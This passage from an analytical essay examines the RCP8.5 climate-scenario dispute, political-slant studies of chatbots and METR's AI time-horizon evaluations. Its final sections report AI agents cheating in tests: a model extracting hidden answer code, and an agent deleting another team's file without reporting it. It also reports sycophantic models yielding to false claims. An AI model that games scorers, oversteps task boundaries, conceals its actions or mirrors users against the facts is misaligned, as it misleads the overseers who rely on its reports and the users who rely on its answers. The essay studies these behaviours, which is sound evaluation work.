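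Some scientists defended RCP8.5 because total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been closer to it than to the lower scenarios. Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that this was a coincidence, because the scenario's errors about fossil fuels and land use had cancelled out. Hausfather has both criticised the scenario and defended the models' record, which is a good sign that his standard doesn't depend on whether a result is alarming.

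Whether the world will burn that much coal is a question of fact, and the assumption that it will now looks less plausible than it did. It was a mistake to describe this worst case as the normal one, but deciding to study a worst case is a judgement about caution, and often a sensible one. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what an unlikely disaster would look like, and a strong forcing makes it easier for modellers to see how their model responds.

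### Gold standard science

The dispute reached American law on 23 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order criticises federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and sets rules for how they handle science. Its definition of "scientific information" includes models as well as data and factual inputs, so it does not treat a model's output as mere opinion.

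A careful modeller would welcome many of its rules. Agencies must publish the data and code behind influential findings, with some exceptions, and must explain how uncertainty passes through a model. When they describe a model's results, they should mention the important assumptions. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenarios are pertinent to the decision.

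The rules on enforcement are more worrying. A political appointee in each agency oversees the process for judging violations and can refer employees for discipline. Someone has to decide what counts as "overly precautionary", and an appointee who dislikes a projection would be tempted to call it that. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market think tank CEI, praises the order as a "sea-change". Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, calls it a smoke screen for a political agenda. The order's wording alone can't settle which of them is right, and a fairer test is whether the administration held science it liked to the same rules.

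Its first big test was the report by Christy and colleagues. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose the five authors, who had less than two months to write a draft. In July 2025 they concluded that climate models "offer little guidance" on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that oversensitive models and extreme scenarios together exaggerate future warming. The report came out as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for regulating them.

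In their report, Christy and colleagues reprinted a figure from the supplement to the check of 17 old projections. The figure shows that most of the projections had overestimated future carbon dioxide, but the report left out the finding that most of the models had done well on temperature. Hausfather complained about this in Skeptical Science's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*. Judith Curry, one of the report's authors, denied mis-citing him in a 2025 post on her blog, *DOE Climate Assessment Report*. The figure is genuine and supports what the report says about emissions. But the report also has a chapter on how badly models match observations, and readers of that chapter needed to know that most of the models had passed this test.

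More than 85 climate scientists reviewed the DOE climate report and said it cherry-picked evidence, according to Inside Climate News' *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report 'Fundamentally Incorrect'*. Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) reports that they called the criticism of RCP8.5 "valid" where researchers had used the scenario as a simple prediction, but denied that the IPCC had misused it. This concession makes the rest of their review more credible. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) says that fundamental physics leads to the same conclusion about future warming as the models do. If so, faults in the simulations aren't enough to make the warming a matter of opinion.

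The administration did not meet its own standard of openness. At the end of January 2026, a federal judge, William Young, ruled that Wright and the group had broken a law on the transparency of advisory committees, according to Discover Wildlife's *Climate scientist whose work shaped modern climate science*. He did not strike down the report, so the EPA could still use it. The lawsuit also brought out emails in which the Energy Department's own scientists called the report "misleading", "unjustified" and "hypocritical", among other things (Waldman, 2026, *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*).

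The critics of RCP8.5 won their argument a few months later. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) sets out new scenarios for the next round of climate simulations, including a medium one that follows current policy and a high one for exploring severe risks. Cockerill (2026), in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*, reports that scientists dropped the old worst case as "implausible". Trump wrote "good riddance" on social media. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, call his claims about the scenario and the IPCC false.

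Dropping a scenario corrects an assumption about emissions, but it does not show that climate models respond wrongly to emissions. Pielke, who spent years attacking RCP8.5, also questions whether the new high scenario that replaces it is realistic in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026). But in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (2026), he estimates that the plausible scenarios lead to between 2 and 3 °C of warming by 2100 compared with the late nineteenth century, with a median of 2.1 °C. Estimating warming from emissions requires a climate model, so a sceptic who quotes his figure against alarmists is also relying on one.

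## When chatbot answers are taken as political opinion

Anyone can eventually check a climate projection against measured temperatures, but one paragraph from a chatbot may contain a date, a forecast and a moral judgement. Many critics on the right call such answers left-wing opinion, while critics on the left object that they repeat old prejudices about race and sex. Either complaint can be correct, but whether an answer is a statement of fact depends on its content, and some of the loudest disputes have been about answers that mix facts with values.

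### How judgement enters an answer

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far. It then picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step is arithmetic, but the probabilities depend on billions of parameters, which in turn depend on choices people made.

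The developer chooses the training text, and a program adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. Its answers are therefore more likely to reflect views that appear often in that text. A developer who includes more newspapers and fewer internet forums may shift the model's politics without meaning to.

Next comes a round of training on what a good answer looks like. Human raters compare pairs of answers, or another model grades answers against written standards. One common method gives each answer a score s, chosen so that

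P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If 70 per cent of raters prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, the cautious answer scores about 0.85 higher, and further training makes answers like it more likely. A rater may prefer an answer because it is true, because it is polite or because it matches her politics, and the score doesn't distinguish these reasons.

The company usually adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that users don't normally see, such as to present both sides of political questions. It may also filter out some kinds of answer. The user's wording matters too, since "Why does rent control fail?" invites a different answer from "Does rent control work?" *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, lists what federal agencies may ask AI vendors to disclose,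 including both rounds of training, system prompts, filters and any changes a reseller makes.

A critic of CovidSim could ask why the team set R0 to 2.4. An LLM has no single parameter that represents a view about rent control, so outsiders usually have to infer the developer's choices from the answers. They can easily suspect a bias this way, but it is hard to prove or disprove.

The developer's influence on a chatbot hardly matters for some answers, because readers can check them against a record. If a chatbot says that the United States moved its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem in 2018 and links to an official record, the reader can confirm the move herself. She needs to open the link to do so, because chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't support their answers. The developer's choices may affect whether the chatbot mentions the move, but they don't change the fact that it happened.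 She can't check an answer about which president did the most against antisemitism in the same way, because no official record settles that question.

### The 2019 dispute over biased algorithms

In January 2019, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote on Twitter, "When you don't address human bias, that bias gets automated". She had made the same point at a public event a few days earlier, and a reporter for the conservative website The Daily Wire had mocked her for suggesting that algorithms, which run on mathematics, could be racist. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites her tweet as an example of Democrats' doubts about the neutrality of automated systems.

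Ocasio-Cortez's claim was a statement of fact. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on its managers' past decisions. If the managers turned down good applicants from one group, the program may learn to do the same. An auditor can check by comparing the scores of equally qualified applicants. The reporter was right that the program only does sums, but correct sums can still give a bad answer if the numbers that went into them were bad. O'Neil's line about opinions embedded in mathematics is right about that much. Ocasio-Cortez's remark doesn't show that any particular program is biased, though, and finding out requires testing the program.

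By 2025, prominent conservatives were making much the same argument. Elon Musk, for example, blamed left-wing bias in AI on "woke" training data. Agreeing with him means rejecting the 2019 view that mathematics made an algorithm neutral. People who agreed with Ocasio-Cortez have no reason to dismiss his complaint in advance.

### The Missouri complaint

On 23 June 2025, researchers at a conservative advocacy group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI ranked Donald Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot gave no ranking.

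About two weeks later, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta demanding an explanation. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, described the request as "a straightforward historical question". In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained of results that seemed to disregard "objective historical facts". As evidence, he cited the embassy move, Trump's Jewish relatives and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states.

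Those are facts, but they don't produce a ranking by themselves. Suppose that president A deserves 9 out of 10 for supporting Israel and 3 for confronting antisemites at home, while president B deserves 5 and 7. If support for Israel makes up a share w of the total, their scores are

A = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w
B = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w,

and A comes out ahead only if w is more than one half. Better evidence might change the 9 or the 3. It can't determine w, which depends on what the person doing the ranking cares about.

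A ranking can still be badly supported. Meta AI's answer put Joe Biden first, even though it said the search results contained no direct information on his stance. MRC Free Speech America objected that Gemini's answer brought up Trump's "very fine people on both sides" remark, made after a far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017. Grok's answer added that Trump later condemned neo-Nazis, and a fair summary should include that. The group also pointed out that one annual count of antisemitic incidents rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024, with most of the increase under Biden. It is much harder to establish how much of that increase Biden caused than to confirm the count.

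Nobody in this dispute used the labels consistently. The group's vice president, Dan Schneider, mocked Gemini because it "pretends to have an opinion on antisemitism", while Bailey treated the same answer as a false statement of fact. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a column hostile to the letters, expressed hope that ChatGPT would remain free to "say true things about President Trump", and gave ranking him last as an example. But if that ranking is an opinion rather than a factual error, it can't be an example of a true statement.

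The reversed-result test can be applied here because two chatbots had put Trump first. Schneider praised Musk, whose company makes one of them, Grok, for his "clarity". Bailey could defend first place as the right answer only if the ranking is a matter of fact. If his objection was to chatbots passing off opinions as facts, it applied equally to Grok, but Platformer noted that Musk's company had received no letter. Microsoft did get one, even though Copilot had avoided the problem by giving no ranking. The letter wrongly stated that Copilot had put Trump last, contradicting the chatbot test it cited.

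Bailey had a better argument in consumer-protection law. If a company promises customers that its chatbot is neutral, an investigator can check both the promise and the chatbot's behaviour. But the letter to Microsoft doesn't quote any such promise, and answers to one question on one day are weak evidence when chance affects every answer. Genevieve Lakier, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general can't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how private companies' products rank the president. The libertarian magazine Reason also attacked the letters, as did the free-speech group FIRE in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*.

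### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when people ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must not slant its answers toward dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user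 asks for them or can readily see them.

Unlike Bailey, the order treats facts and judgements separately, and it allows judgements as long as they are stated openly. A company can meet this requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. Nguyen similarly asked epidemiologists to state their own judgements alongside their models' output.

The order gives three examples of failures, and only the first is plainly about facts. An AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images, so a user who wanted to know what the Founding Fathers looked like would have got a false answer. In the second example, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. Anyone can test for this unequal treatment by changing one word of the request, even though the refusal isn't a factual claim. The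 third example was an answer that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This is a moral opinion that no evidence could refute, though most people would surely reject it.

The order's description of DEI causes the trouble because it includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and some claims about these concepts are factual. For example, researchers can send employers identical job applications under different names and count the replies. If a model answered such a question accurately, one official might think it broke the neutrality principle while another thought it satisfied the truth-seeking principle. But a model that blamed discrimination for every difference between groups would be going beyond the evidence, and a critic of any politics could fairly say so.

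OMB's December 2025 memo turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. People tend to call claims factual when they agree with them, so some reports will probably be about true statements that somebody disliked. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

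The memo does not set a pass mark for neutrality. Agencies may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of matching prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) criticised this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure it.

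The rules spread during 2026 anyway. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, put the two principles into a draft contract clause (Venable, 2026, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*). Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and other companies still had objections to a revised draft in August, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA accepted some of the comments and issued its policy for new contracts on about 1 October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with 19 October as the effective date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance to purchasing officials (Harper, 2026,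 *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Slant as readers see it

One way to measure slant is to ask the public. In 2025, Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies. They then showed the answers, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them and made 180,126 judgements about their slant.

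Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the language models leaned toward Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business.

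Democrats also thought the answers leaned left, which the hostile media effect alone can't explain. Psychologists use that term for the way partisans tend to see even balanced news coverage as biased against their own side, which would have led Democrats to think the answers leaned right. Something in the text itself must have given both groups the impression that it leaned left.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News*, had 179 Republicans read opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, after an LLM had replaced the emotive words in some of them with milder ones. The milder wording didn't change how much the Republicans trusted the headlines. In a second experiment the LLM also reframed the issue, and conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, with no backlash among liberals. If chatbot answers work the same way, mild wording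 alone won't make them seem neutral.

Readers can see a slant in an answer that contains no mistakes. Most of the 30 questions involved trade-offs between values, so the results mainly concern opinions rather than facts that one party dislikes. An accurate answer on gun control could list five good arguments for it and two against, and readers would be right to notice the imbalance. But many Americans might also see a slant in a plain statement that humans are warming the planet. A company that adjusted its model until nobody saw a slant might have to make such answers less accurate.

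Westwood and his colleagues found that instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw, particularly among Republicans. This is encouraging for companies that want to sell to the government. It also suggests that a model's slant isn't fixed, since a sentence or two in the prompt can change it.

### Slant under direct tests

Other researchers skip the readers and give the models a questionnaire. In Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, the questionnaire was the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that Germans use to find out which party they agree with. It contains 38 policy statements, and each party has answered yes, neutral or no to every one. The researchers had seven or so downloadable models do the same, coded the answers as 0, 1 and 2, and calculated

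alignment = average over the statements of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2).

They used the alignments to fill an imaginary parliament with five parties, spaced evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model's score is the average position of the seats. For example, if the parties, from left to right, got 28, 24, 20, 16 and 12 of 100 seats, the score would be −0.20, or 20 per cent left of centre.

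All the models came out left of centre, by an average of 9 per cent for the smallest, 14 per cent for the middle-sized and 22 per cent for the largest. These figures depend on some debatable choices. Exler and colleagues followed the parliament's seating order, which puts the Greens in the middle, although they describe the party elsewhere as centre-left. A model that matched only the Greens would therefore count as perfectly neutral. Language also affected the answers, and one model answered "neutral" to 21 of the statements in German but to none of them in English.

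The models' answers were opinions because the researchers asked for opinions, telling each model to evaluate the statements "with your opinion" and never to explain itself. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the arguments about a speed limit may never see the view it gave in the questionnaire.

In a harsher test, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Western Politics*) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the name of a party or leader, and asked which was more plausible. Across the American party questions, the models linked Democrats with something good 600 times and Republicans 48 times. They linked Democrats with something bad 43 times and Republicans 580 times.

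A forced choice shows which way a model leans but not how far, so what looks like an enormous bias may be smaller than it looks. If a model gives one sentence a 51 per cent chance and the other 49, a program that always picks the likelier one will produce a result of 100 to 0. The comparison of leaders is also complicated by the inclusion of Richard Nixon among the Republicans, since a model that links him with dishonesty may have learned about Watergate. Still, the models rarely declined to choose, although the sensible answer to most of these questions was that neither sentence was more plausible. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells AI security, so they have some interest in finding problems, but that isn't a reason to doubt the counts.

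A single left–right score can also leave out much of how a model behaves. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, although one might expect a left-leaning model to mistake left-wing articles for neutral ones. A model's slant may also change more slowly than the politics around it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

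All of this assumes that a model has a political position to measure. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested that assumption with 13 models and 38 claims, such as that Brazil should decriminalise abortion. A separate LLM played the user in five-turn conversations in Portuguese. It either asked repeatedly for the model's opinion or argued about the claim without ever asking for it. The simulated user supported the claim in one conversation, opposed it in another and was undecided in a third.

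Another LLM then read the model's last reply and judged which side it took. If a model ended up agreeing with the supporter and also with the opponent, Nogueira and colleagues counted it as mirroring the user. If it took the same side in at least two of the three conversations and never took the other side, they counted it as having a position. The table gives the share of the 38 claims for some of the models:

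| Model | Mirrored the user when asked | Mirrored the user in a debate | Had a position when asked | Had a position in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 21% | 3% |
| Sabiá-4 | 61% | 92% | 40% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 40% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% | 55% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 61% |

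Across all 13 models, the median rate of mirroring rose from 50 per cent when the user asked for an opinion to 79 per cent when the user argued. A critic who wants to prove that one of the more pliable chatbots is left-wing or right-wing can argue that side's case for five turns and then take a screenshot.

A model that agrees with everybody about abortion has no stable view that critics could attribute to its maker. The same behaviour is worse on questions of fact. Some models gave in to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change, and so told at least one user something false.

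The researchers ran each combination of claim, user and method only once per model, so chance probably accounts for some of the changes. Their company, Maritaca AI, makes two of the 13 models, but neither did well enough to raise suspicion of bias. In debates, its Sabiá-4 mirrored the user more than most models did, and the company's other model was at the median. The results for Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that developers can build models that maintain their positions. Whether developers should do so is partly a question of values for claims about abortion, but hardly so for claims about vaccines.

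### What a warning about bias does

Politicians can tell people that a chatbot is biased whether or not it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of such warnings on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Every participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

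Before the conversation, a quarter of the people saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may have biases despite efforts to balance them, with no direction given. The third group read that ChatGPT's training text leaned toward the other party, which meant a liberal skew for Republicans and a right-wing one for Democrats. The fourth group read the same warning, along with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

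People rated their agreement with the mistaken claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation:

| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasion compared with the blank screen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias in no particular direction | About the same | None detectable |
| Warning of bias toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
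| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

The strongest warning, a few sentences about ChatGPT's politics, reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by more than a quarter. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent, though ChatGPT still changed many minds.

People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the others, and they were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured this by having an LLM compare pairs of transcripts. They see it as a sign of motivated reasoning, and it does resemble earlier experiments in which people spent longer on arguments they disliked. But a fair-minded person who has just heard that a source is biased might also ask it more questions.

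The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was well within the margin of error. Republicans who saw the blank screen were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings raised that suspicion in both parties to about the same level. Strong partisans didn't react more than weak ones, and it made no detectable difference whether a person's own party tends to favour the mistaken claim.

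The two versions of the warning can't both be right about the overall balance of ChatGPT's training text, yet they reduced ChatGPT's influence on both sides. People had no way to check either version. The researchers' instruction to argue for one side was a better reason to distrust ChatGPT than its training text, since the instruction probably affected these conversations more.

People who read the strongest warning found ChatGPT less persuasive and trusted chatbots in general slightly less. The experiment doesn't show that the warnings made people see ChatGPT's factual claims as opinions, because nobody asked them to label the claims as one or the other. Whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a question of fact, and a person who read the warning may still have seen it as one while suspecting that ChatGPT had picked its evidence selectively. One of the six claims, that the government should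 cut spending as a household would, is partly a value judgement.

The neutral warning is the more hopeful result for companies. In the experiments on statistics, a vague statement of uncertainty clearly lowered trust in a number. Here, DiGiuseppe and Robison detected no harm to ChatGPT from a general admission of possible bias, while a warning that named the other party did harm it. However, these results come from one short conversation with one model, and people gave their final answers immediately afterwards.

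Most people who saw the blank screen had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. But no survey from 2026 seems to have asked whether people consider AI more neutral than journalists, scientists or other human sources, so we don't know how strong a reputation for neutrality chatbots have to lose.

The experiment also had no group who read that ChatGPT leaned toward their own party. If participants discounted any biased source, that warning should have made them harder to persuade too. If it had made them easier to persuade, that would suggest they objected to the other party's bias rather than to bias in general.

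## How the same judgements apply to claims from AI evaluations

People also judge AI systems by evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves and produce a score, a rate or a description. Critics dismiss these results in two ways that are also familiar in epidemiology, though the results may seem less open to argument than a chatbot's paragraph on rent control. Some object to the choices made in producing the result. Others say that whoever published it wanted it to come out that way, which is easy to suspect when many testers sell AI or depend on companies that do.

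### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the field's most quoted numbers, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

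The 27 hours measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, which carry out a task step by step with software tools, are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The researchers collected 170 tasks, from picking out the one shell script from four file names (3 seconds) to greatly speeding up a program that tests share-trading strategies (8 hours). Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours would give 4 hours. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked the results.

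So far, most of this is observation. Somebody took 56 minutes to write a script, and a model either passed the same test or failed it. The time horizon itself comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to these records:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. A program finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

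The same curve gives the length of task a model can manage at other success rates. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With an illustrative β of 0.6, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, or about a fifth as long. If the 50 per cent horizon is 27 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is about 5.4 hours. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent ones.

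The shape of the curve is also a choice. The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests an alternative, in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of human work in a task. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), as with radioactive decay. The table applies both curves to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Success rate required | Longest task, METR's curve with β = 0.6 | Longest task, half-life curve |
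|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

An enthusiast could quote the top row and a sceptic the bottom one without misreporting the curve. The bottom row is the least trustworthy because it extends the curve far beyond what the tests can support. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

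Which success rate matters depends on what the model is for. Someone who can check its work and throw away the failures may accept 50 per cent, while a hospital would not. Choosing a rate is partly a value judgement, but the choice hardly affected the trend in the 2025 data, where the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80 per cent horizon every 204.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly that length. METR reports that it always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because success depends so much on the task, a user who gives it the same job ten times shouldn't expect five successes.

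### How much the choices matter

The human times came from people who were new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on a small set of real problems from METR's own software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. METR says its times are best read as those of a new hire or freelancer, so a manager who pictures an experienced employee will overestimate the model.

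*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much the results depend on the treatment of human completion times. METR had used only the times from people's successful attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

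The trend is more reliable because an error that affects every task equally doesn't change it. If all the tasks take people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best testers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The true horizons would then be growing faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

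Equal steps on the graph may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They are statisticians at Berkeley, and they offer improved estimates rather than a reason to abandon the measure.

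The longest tasks have been the weakest part of the data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR and says she doesn't take the number literally, partly because the human times for many long tasks were guesses. METR (2026) had recently enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which was a good reason to build the harder set it used in November.

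Testers must also decide what to do when a model cheats. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task didn't allow as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR warned that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

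Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs on eight-hour tasks but cheats in 25 of those 60. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheats count as successes, 47 per cent (35 out of 75) if they are left out, and 35 per cent if they count as failures. If these tasks were the only evidence and β were 0.6, the horizon would be about 12.8, 6.9 or 3.9 hours. The 12.8-hour figure is closest to what the model can get past a marking program, and the 3.9-hour figure is closest to what it does honestly when cheating is possible. A critic can fairly demand to know how the cheats were counted.

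The software around a model can matter as much. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for one OpenAI model on the same test of unfamiliar puzzles. The model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and 62.7 per cent with a neutral one. Both scores can be correct. A company that sells the model with its harness has a reason to care about the first, while a researcher comparing models from several companies needs the second.

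Even with all these choices, the time horizon is much closer to a measurement than CovidSim's 510,000 deaths were, because the model actually attempted the tasks. It most resembles the Imperial team's early estimate of cases in Wuhan. In both cases, researchers inferred a number from a record of real events and some debatable assumptions. The horizon isn't an opinion, because better measurements of human times or a different set of tasks could prove it wrong.

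### What counts as cheating

A behavioural rate depends more on definitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each model, acting as an agent, cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

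Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of behaviour that the company counts as cheating. An agent may tamper with the scorer, reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

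Whether the agent deleted the file is a matter of fact, but whether that was cheating rather than carelessness depends on the definition of cheating. Under METR's narrower wording, it would depend on whether the task had ruled out deleting other teams' files. If an agent tampered with the scorer in 3 runs out of 100, defeated the task's purpose in 5 and crossed a boundary in 8, one tester could honestly report a cheating rate of 3 per cent by counting only the tampering, and another could report 16 per cent by counting all three. Events can't refute a definition, but people can ask whether it suits the purpose. An employer would probably want to know about the deleted file whatever the tester called it.

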